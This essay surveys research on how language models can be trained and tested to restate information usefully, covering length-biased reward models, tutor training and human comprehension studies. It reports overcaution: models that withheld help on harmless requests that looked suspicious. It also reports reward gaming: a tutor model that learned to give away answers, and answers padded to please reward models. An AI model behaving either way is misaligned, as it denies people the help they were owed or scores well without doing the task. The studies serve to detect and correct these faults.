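Later methods are more flexible. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that rewards rose steeply with length among short answers and levelled off among longer ones. Its method trains a small model to predict the reward from length alone, then trains the reward model until its scores no longer follow that prediction. The paper also mentions ALBM, a method that adjusts its correction to the prompt. That is closer to what is needed for restatement, although a pharmacist and a first-time patient can send the same prompt and need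 different amounts of it.

Some corrections for the bias toward longer answers go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that state-of-the-art reward models can penalise wordiness, and argues that the goal should be to stop a wrong answer from beating a right one because of its length. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested an existing method that removed 77% to 89% of the extra length but reversed the bias, so that the model preferred the shorter answer.

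A well-designed correction can avoid this trade-off, at least on benchmarks. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training doubled the average length of one model's answers, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A method that rescales the rewards raised the model's score on a test of chat quality from 77.2 to 92.8, and its answers averaged 1,178 tokens.

All these methods avoid rewarding a model just for including a sentence. They can't determine whether the dose reminder would help a particular reader, because the preference data they use doesn't contain that information.

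### A rubric for harmful repetition

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, directly targeted repetition in models that accept images and can either think before answering or answer at once. Their test, PatternEval, has 2,415 prompts with images, chosen because they tend to expose four faults: leaked reasoning, repetition, contradiction, and a show of reasoning that doesn't support the conclusion.

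Another model judges each answer. Its instructions for repetition draw roughly the distinction that a length penalty misses:

| Counts as a fault | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Repeating a conclusion, recommendation or disclaimer frequently or several times in a row | Limited repetition that emphasises a key point |
| Restating the same information in the analysis, summary and final answer, even in new words | One closing restatement that connects the reasoning to the answer |
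| Going back over the same candidates or calculations | Necessary repetition in a list whose items differ |

For example, an answer shouldn't give a painting's title and artist in a heading and again under "Basic Information", but a worked solution can restate its result at the end.

All 25 models repeated themselves more when they answered without thinking first. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 5.1% without thinking to 0.5% with it, and Kimi K2.6's fell from 16.7% to 0.1%. The researchers selected difficult prompts, so these rates would be lower on ordinary ones.

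To train against the faults, Wang and colleagues first needed a cheaper judge. They collected 90,000 answers, had three large models label them, and kept the 52,344 on which all three agreed about every fault. They then trained a smaller model, PatternRM, to predict the labels from the text. The rest of the training works like this:

1. The assistant writes eight answers to each prompt.
2. A checker gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
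3. PatternRM checks a random 60% of the answers. It subtracts 0.05 for repetition, 0.05 for leaked reasoning and 0.02 for each of the other faults, up to 0.1 in total.
4. Training makes the answers that scored above the average for their prompt more likely.

A wrong answer always scores 0, so the assistant can't gain by being concise and wrong. The researchers trained two small Qwen models this way, using 44,200 prompts, and compared them with versions rewarded only for correctness. These are the results without thinking:

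| Model and training | Answers with harmful repetition | Accuracy on PatternEval | Accuracy on ten other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 33.0% | 45.7% | 75.8% |
| 4B, correctness only | 43.8% | 48.1% | 77.9% |
| 4B, with penalties for faults | 18.8% | 47.3% | 76.0% |
| 8B, before training | 25.3% | 49.4% | 76.7% |
| 8B, correctness only | 36.3% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
| 8B, with penalties for faults | 15.2% | 50.7% | 78.9% |

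Rewarding correctness alone increased repetition by about 11 percentage points. Adding the penalties more than halved repetition, but lowered accuracy on the other tests by 1.9 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger one. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models may need some wordy trial and error to reach the right answer. The reported configuration is for a single run, so differences of less than a point could be due to chance.

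The trained models scored better on a rubric much like the one used to train them, but the study didn't measure whether people understood the answers. The rubric also has no criterion about the reader. The dose reminder would probably pass as emphasis, but a correct answer without it also earns the full reward. The assistant can therefore learn to leave out bad repetition, but it gets no extra reward for adding a restatement that a reader needs.

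### Rewarding what happens later in the conversation

A restatement often pays off after the answer, when the reader avoids a mistake or doesn't have to ask again. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, developed a reward that takes later turns into account:

1. The assistant writes several possible replies to a conversation in progress.
2. For each reply, a second model plays the user, who has a goal such as finishing an article, and continues the conversation for a few turns.
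3. The system scores each continued conversation for success at the task and for how engaging it was, then subtracts a penalty for its length.
4. The average score over the possible continuations becomes the reward for the original reply.
5. Training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely.

The score for a conversation is

success + engagement − min(*λ* × tokens, 1)

where *λ* sets the strength of the length penalty. This penalty covers the whole conversation, so a sentence that prevents a long misunderstanding can pay for itself. In one example, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. A reward for immediate helpfulness favoured a complete program based on guesses, while the new reward favoured asking what the user wanted.

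The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it with simulated users:

| Version | Similarity of document to target (0–100) | Coding tasks passed | Maths problems solved | Tokens per maths conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 3,400 |
| Original, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 2,900 |
| Trained on later turns | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 2,370 |

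In a study with 201 real people writing documents, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. It could still be annoying, and one participant complained of having to repeat information. On a set of questions it hadn't trained on, the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

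This reward can only count misunderstandings that affect the simulated conversation. If a user misreads the dose limit, says "Thanks" and leaves, the conversation looks like a success.

### Rewarding a simulated student's progress

Tutor training can uncover hidden misunderstandings by testing the student. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used one small model as the tutor and another as the student:

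1. The two models discuss a maths problem that the student usually gets wrong, for up to 16 turns. They do this eight times for each problem.
2. After each conversation, the student attempts the problem several times.
3. Judge models check whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it was helpful.
4. The reward is the share of the student's attempts that were correct, minus *λ* if any judge objected.
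5. Training makes the tutor's messages from the better conversations more likely.

The results depended heavily on *λ*. These are some of the settings they tried:

| Tutor | Increase in student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| *λ* = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| *λ* = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| *λ* = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
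| *λ* = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

When only the student's success counted, the tutor learned to tell the student the answer. The student could then score well without learning anything, because the conversation was still in its context during the test. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning requires a delayed test with new problems, and they didn't test the tutor with real students.

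Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used a simpler method. They generated several tutor messages, predicted how likely each was to get a correct reply from the student, and had GPT-4o rate the teaching in each one. The tutor trained on the combined scores did better on predicted student success, but they didn't test it with real students either.

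### A proposed way to train restatement

A developer could combine these methods to teach an assistant when to restate something. This is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it:

1. Pair the same question with different simulated readers. For "Why did my bond fund fall when interest rates rose?", one reader could be a beginner and another an expert. Only the simulator sees these profiles. The assistant sees what it would see in a real chat, such as earlier messages.
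2. Have the assistant write several answers, some with a restatement and some without. Include one with filler of the same length, so that extra words alone can't explain a better result.
3. Let each reader read an answer and talk about something else, then remove the answer from the reader's view.
4. Ask a question that requires using the information, such as "New bonds now pay less than yours. Has yours gained or lost value?"
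5. Reward the answer for the reader's performance, minus the time it took to read.

If *V* is the value of understanding the point, the reward is

*V* × share of later questions answered correctly − reading time.

With the figures from the earlier bond example, *V* is 120 seconds and the worked example takes 20 seconds to read:

| Reader and addition | Correct without it | Correct with it | Benefit | Change in reward |
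|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, worked example | 50% | 85% | 42 seconds | +22 |
| Expert, worked example | 98% | 99.4% | 1.7 seconds | −18 |
| Either reader, filler | No change | No change | 0 seconds | −20 |

The same worked example raises the reward with one reader and lowers it with the other. If the assistant can't tell from the earlier messages which reader it has, it should learn to do what works best on average.

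The filler resembles an idea behind Crome, a method outlined in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025). Crome trains reward models on altered examples that separate real improvements from changes in style.

### Readers who understand too easily

The proposal depends on simulated readers getting confused about as often as real ones. Suppose only 10% of the simulated beginners misunderstand the first explanation, instead of 50%. A worked example that helps 70% of those who misunderstand would then save beginners an average of 8.4 seconds but take 20 seconds to read, so training would teach the assistant to leave it out for beginners. Language models also don't forget text that is still in their context, so the method removes the answer before the test. Even then, a model playing a beginner may already know how bonds work.

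In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model whom to imitate doesn't solve this problem. When they asked GPT-5.4 to play as particular chess players, it chose the player's actual move 23% of the time. They then trained a simulator on records from many players and adapted a copy to each one, which raised the figure to 51%. Their simulators also matched individual students better than GPT-5.4 did in maths and second-language writing.

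But Yang and colleagues also wanted simulators that respond to teaching, which they measured by how often the simulator switched to the correct answer after guidance. The chess simulators switched 91% of the time, and GPT-5.4 switched 72% of the time. A simulated student who accepts every correction at once would get a perfect score, even if the real student would have stayed confused. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance for the study, so there is no record of how the real people would have reacted to it.

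Better student simulators seem to make better tutors. Chess experts rated a tutor trained with one of these simulators as more accurate and more personalised than a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. To train a model to decide when to restate an explanation, a developer would also need records of what real readers misunderstood after one explanation and how many of those readers a second explanation helped.

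Chance is a bigger problem when mistakes are serious. With the dose limit, *V* is 36,000 seconds, so one extra correct answer among 100 simulated readers adds 360 seconds to the average reward, while the reminder takes only five seconds to read. A lucky result could therefore make a useless reminder look valuable unless the developer runs a very large number of simulations.

### Teaching to the test and pleasing the judge

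An assistant could also learn to repeat whatever the test usually asks about. If every question about a medicine concerned the maximum dose, the assistant might state the dose three times and make the warning about alcohol easy to miss. To prevent this, the developer could choose the questions after the assistant has written its answer, and include some about points the answer states only once.

The tutor's penalty for giving away the answer wouldn't suit every question. A student should work out the solution to a maths problem, but someone asking about a dose limit needs the answer.

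Developers would probably combine the new reward with an ordinary reward model, which could bring the padding back. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred clinical answers were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with safety. Students can likewise prefer captions that don't help them learn more. One solution would be to use preferences only to choose between answers that readers understood equally well. Preferences could then improve the tone without favoring answers that readers understood less well.

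### Training, written principles and user settings

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, telling the original model to ask questions improved its scores, but by less than training did. The instructed model often asked unnecessary questions, and one person said it asked the same ones "over and over". People also took longer with it than with the original model. This was a small model from 2024, though, and current models should be better at applying a written principle such as "restate a point if the reader is likely to have missed it and the mistake would matter."

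Written principles are also easier to inspect and change than a trained habit. If an assistant starts leaving out dose limits, a developer can add a sentence to its instructions that day, whereas a new training run takes longer and may change other behaviour. A written principle can also cover a medicine that none of the simulations included. But the assistant can't learn from a principle how many beginners misunderstand a particular explanation, as it could from realistic simulated readers.

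A user setting such as "short answers" shows how much reading time matters to someone, and the developer could account for this in training by multiplying the reading time in the reward. If the setting doubled it, the worked example would still be barely worthwhile for a beginner, with a benefit of 42 seconds against a weighted reading time of 40. If the setting tripled it, the assistant should leave the example out. The dose reminder would still be worth including if reading time were multiplied by ten.

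## How could one test whether restatement helped?

Estimates of how much a restatement helps a reader depend on figures that are mostly guesses so far, such as how many beginners a worked example helps. Better figures would have to come from tests with people. Automatic measures of redundancy are easier to run, but they compare an answer with the text before it, not with what the reader remembers.

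### Counting new information

*Quantifying Information Gain and Redundancy in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Gorle, Yadav and Weissman, 2025) proposes two measures. Information Gain per Turn is the amount of new information in a response, in bits. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so an answer that narrows eight equally likely possibilities to one provides three bits. Token Waste Ratio is the share of a response that is redundant given the conversation so far.

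Suppose the woman with the antibiotic asks how long the course lasts, and any whole number of days from three to ten is equally likely. The assistant has already told her to stay upright after each capsule. If each word counts as one token, two possible replies score as follows:

| Reply | Information gain | Token waste |
|---|---|---|
| "Seven days." | 3 bits | 0% |
| "Seven days. Stay upright for 30 minutes after each capsule." | 3 bits | 80% (8 of 10 words) |

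The second reply scores much worse, and it is worse if she remembers the instruction. But if she has forgotten it and thinks it's equally likely that she can or can't lie down straight away, the reminder gives her one more bit of information. The measures don't count that bit because they are calculated as if she still knows everything in the transcript.

They are better at showing when a model is stuck. Gorle and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o, and found that information gain fell over a conversation when the user added nothing new.

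He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, developed a measure that also recognises paraphrases. It converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so similar sentences get similar lists. In a simplified form, a sentence adds

½ log₂(1 + *w*/*c*)

to the score, where *w* is its relevance to the question and *c* is how much the conversation has already established about the same point. Each sentence then increases *c* by *w*. If both start at 1, the first statement adds 0.5 bits, an exact repeat adds 0.29 and another adds 0.21.

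When He and colleagues padded answers with redundant text, the average score rose by 0.111. Adding new, relevant information raised it by 5.697, about 50 times as much. The measure therefore distinguishes new information from redundancy, as intended, but it doesn't account for time, so a reminder a week later scores the same as a repeat in the next sentence. The score also can't fall when an answer gets longer, so it can't show when extra text has confused somebody. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't meant to measure how the user's own beliefs change.

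One could also count the tokens a model uses for each correct fact. In *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), 12 of 13 models used more tokens per correct fact in conversations than in answers to single questions. Reminding the user of a fact the model has already given would also make this figure worse.

*MedConsultBench* (2026), a test for AI systems that carry out medical consultations, counts only ineffective repetition as bad. If an assistant repeats itself in 4 of 20 turns and 3 of those repeats are effective, its bad repetition rate is 1 in 20, or 5%. Someone still has to decide which repeats were effective.

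### A checklist that credits each point once

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) studied users whose harmless requests look harmful at first. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that it's for a marketing course. They simulated 5,970 conversations of 4 to 12 turns, starting from 398 such requests, and tested 14 models. For each request, they made a checklist of the harmless information the user needed, with 18 items on average. A model got credit for each item only once per conversation.

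They also measured redundancy, which is the share of the items covered in a turn that the model had already covered earlier:

| Conversation | Redundancy at turn 4 | Redundancy at turn 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The user clarifies the harmless purpose | 36.2% | 77.4% |
| The user doesn't clarify it | 44.2% | 59.2% |

Redundancy rose more when users explained themselves. The researchers' explanation is that the models had covered most of the checklist by then. If a model has covered 16 of 18 items, an answer that covers six items can include at most two new ones, so its redundancy is at least 67%. A high rate late in a conversation can therefore mean that the model has already been very helpful.

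Redundancy can also mean that the user needed to hear something again. If she asks the model to go back over three items that confused her, a good answer is 100% redundant. Information gain and the checklist both count a useful reminder as waste, as YapBench does in single answers.

### Outcomes that matter to the reader

Whether a reminder was useful depends on what happens to the reader. Take the painkiller again, and suppose its label allows two tablets every four hours but no more than eight in 24 hours:

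| Outcome | How to measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Hide the answer and ask about the limit straight away | Whether she will remember it |
| Delayed recall | Ask a week later | Whether she forgot it or never understood it |
| Correct action | Ask her to plan a day's doses | Whether she would be as careful at home |
| Time taken | Time her from opening the answer to finishing the plan | Whether she was quick because she skipped something |
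| Requests for clarification | Count her follow-up questions | Misunderstandings she isn't aware of |

An immediate test can't replace a delayed one. *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024) compared people who learned from a book, the web or a chatbot, and the gap between the book and chatbot groups was smaller after two weeks than straight after the lesson.

Satisfaction ratings are useful for finding out whether a reminder annoyed people, but they are a poor guide to whether it helped. Students often prefer captions that don't improve their learning, and the same problem appears when they study with AI. In *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues compared using an LLM with taking notes in secondary schools. Students enjoyed using the AI, but they remembered and understood more when they took notes, with or without the AI, according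 to The Doctor Will See You Now.

### Two large studies with real people

Google's experiment on simplified text, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, is a good model for a test of comprehension. Its 4,563 participants read passages on one of six subjects and answered two multiple-choice questions about each passage. Simplification raised scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, but by 14.6 for extracts from biomedical papers. Participants who couldn't look back at the text while answering scored up to about 9 points lower, but simplification helped them about as much as it helped the others.

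Participants also felt more confident and found the task easier after reading simplified text, but their accuracy improved only modestly in many subjects. The researchers concluded that confidence is a poor substitute for a comprehension test.

Two of the six groups saw both versions of each passage, which comes close to testing restatement. But the second version restated the whole passage in simpler words, and no group read the original twice, so any benefit from seeing both could come from the easier words or from reading the information again. The study also had no delayed test, and it excluded people with a background in the subject and those who didn't use English as a primary language, so it can't show whether experts and second-language readers need different amounts of restatement.

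In the Google researchers' pilot studies, people given long passages searched for the answers instead of trying to understand the text. Many written answers were too short to be useful, so the researchers used multiple-choice questions in the main study.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what people do with an assistant's advice. They gave each of 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model, and a control group could use anything else they would normally use at home. Each group gave 600 responses.

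When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

Part of the problem was that people left out symptoms, but each model still mentioned a relevant condition in at least 65.7% of its conversations. Even if everyone who named a relevant condition had learned it from the model, at least 31% of responses came from people who had seen a relevant condition but didn't name one.

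Restating the most likely condition at the end of the chat might have helped some of them, but it might also have done harm, because only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct. Bean and colleagues didn't control whether the models repeated anything, so their results can't show whether restatement helped. They collected the data in 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Current models have more medical knowledge, but people may still not notice or use the right part of an answer.

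### A direct experiment

To test restatement itself, researchers would need answers that are identical except for one sentence. Nobody appears to have done this with a chat assistant. One version of the experiment could work like this:

1. Write a dozen answers on different subjects, each with one point that the reader needs. Make a second version of each that restates this point once and changes nothing else.
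2. Recruit four groups: beginners, experts, people reading in a second language, and people who listen to the answer. Within each group, give each person one answer and choose the version at random.
3. Record how long people spend on the answer, and let them ask a follow-up question.
4. Hide the answer and give people an unrelated task for five minutes. Then ask a question that requires using the point.
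5. Ask about another point that the answer states only once, in case the restatement drew attention away from it.
6. A week later, ask new questions about both points.

For the painkiller, the first question could be "You took two tablets at 8 a.m., noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. When can you take more?" The correct answer is 8 a.m. the next day. Someone who remembers only the four-hour gap will say midnight.

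Half of the participants should skip the immediate questions. Answering them could help people remember the point whether or not they read the restatement, and that could hide any benefit the restatement has a week later.

A third version could repeat the original sentence verbatim. This would show whether the new wording helped or whether people only needed to read the point twice.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Learning Complex Legal Concepts through Storytelling* (2024) describes a smaller trial with a similar structure. One group read the definition of a legal concept, and another read the definition and a story that illustrated it. The researchers recruited both native and non-native English speakers and asked them the same questions again three days later. The trial couldn't isolate the effect of restatement because a story also adds an example.

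### How many people would it take?

Suppose 70% of people answer the question correctly without the restatement, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 75%. The number of people they need for each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.70 and *p*₂ is 0.75. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the restatement does nothing, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. This gives

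*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

for each version, or 2,500 people in total. With 600 people per version, the size of Bean and colleagues' groups, the experiment could reliably detect only a rise of about 7 points. The people who skip the immediate questions need to number 2,500 as well. If a fifth of them don't return after a week, the researchers have to recruit about 3,120.

These numbers are for the average effect across all readers, but the main question is whether restatement helps some readers more than others, which statisticians call an interaction. Simplification does seem to help some readers more. In one of the studies in *Know Your Audience* (2024), readers who knew least about a topic gave the simplest summaries much higher ratings for understanding than the most complex ones. Among readers who already knew the topic well, the ratings did not reliably differ.

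An interaction is harder to detect because the researchers have to compare two effects. If they split the same participants into beginners and experts, each effect comes from half as many people, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one uncertain effect from another doubles the variance again. They therefore need about four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size:

| What restatement does | Beginners | Experts | People per version in each group | Total |
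|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps beginners and does nothing for experts | 70% to 75% | 70% to 70% | 2,560 | About 10,250 |
| Helps beginners and harms experts | 70% to 75% | 70% to 65% | 655 | About 2,620 |

The second pattern is easier to detect because the two effects are 10 points apart instead of 5. But a study that measured only the average effect would find none, because the gain and the loss would cancel out.

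The researchers could recruit fewer people by having each read several answers. If each person read 12 answers, half of them with a restatement, about 850 people would provide 10,250 responses. The researchers would probably need somewhat more, because a restatement may help much more in some answers than in others. Participants could also notice that the questions are usually about the repeated sentence, so the researchers should ask equally often about points that appear once.

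### A cheaper test for models

Developers can't run a trial of this size for every new model, but they can check whether a model adapts by giving it two prompts that differ in only one detail.

Zheng and colleagues used this method to test whether stating a harmless purpose affects how much models help. The models covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist when they got only the suspicious-looking request, and 25.1% to 72.1% when the same request came with its harmless purpose. Since only the stated purpose had changed, the models must have been able to cover more in the first case than they did.

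A test of restatement could use pairs like these:

| Detail that changes | First prompt | Second prompt | Expected change in restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | "Delete old orders from my practice database." | "Delete old orders from my live database. I have no backup." | More |
| Knowledge | "I'm new to bonds. Why did my fund fall?" | "I trade bonds for a living. Why did my fund fall?" | Less |
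| Time | A follow-up question one minute later | The same question a week later | More |
| Channel | A recipe on a screen | The same recipe read aloud, with no screen | More |
| Grammar only | "What is the maximum dose of this tablet per day?" | "what is maximum dose of this tablet for day?" | None |

A model's answers vary, so a developer should run each prompt perhaps 20 times and count how many answers restate the key point. If a model restates the warning about deleted orders in 5 of 20 answers for the practice database and 16 of 20 for the live one, it is adapting in the right direction. A model that always or never restates the warning isn't adapting. The grammar pair tests whether a model starts explaining the basics to a pharmacist because she left out "the".

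A change in the right direction can still be too small, though. If a model restates the warning in 1 of 20 answers for the practice database and 4 of 20 for the live one, most people with a live database still see it only once. The expected changes are also predictions, which the human experiment would need to confirm. Still, a developer could run these five pairs in an afternoon to check whether an update has stopped a model from adjusting its restatement to the reader.

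### Checking the automated judge

Developers will probably want another model to label whether each answer contains a restatement. They should first have at least two people independently label a sample of answers, then compare the model's labels with both sets. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls human evaluation the gold standard for readability, although it is expensive and slow.

Zheng and colleagues did this for their checklist with 50 conversations. Two of the researchers agreed on whether an answer covered an item 78.0% of the time, and the judge model agreed with them 72.5% and 78.8% of the time. The judge therefore agreed with each researcher about as often as they agreed with each other, but each pair disagreed on more than a fifth of the items.

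Simple agreement can also be misleading when restatements are rare. If only 5 of 100 sentences are restatements, a judge that never finds any agrees with people 95% of the time. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The useless judge would score (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0. Zheng and colleagues got a similar result when they asked people whether the simulated users' messages sounded natural. Most raters said yes for 82.1% of the messages, but kappa was only 0.057, so the raters hardly agreed on which messages were unnatural.

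A judge that can find restatements may still fail to identify which ones help. To test this, researchers could give it pairs of answers from the human experiment and have it predict which version people understood better, then compare its predictions with the actual scores. They should use answers that weren't used to develop the judge. They should check the results separately for beginners, experts, second-language readers and listeners, because a judge could do well on average while always picking the version that suits experts.

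Simulated readers need the same check. When Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with a model playing each patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. A developer who relied on them would have overestimated how well people understood the advice and wouldn't have known which answers to improve.
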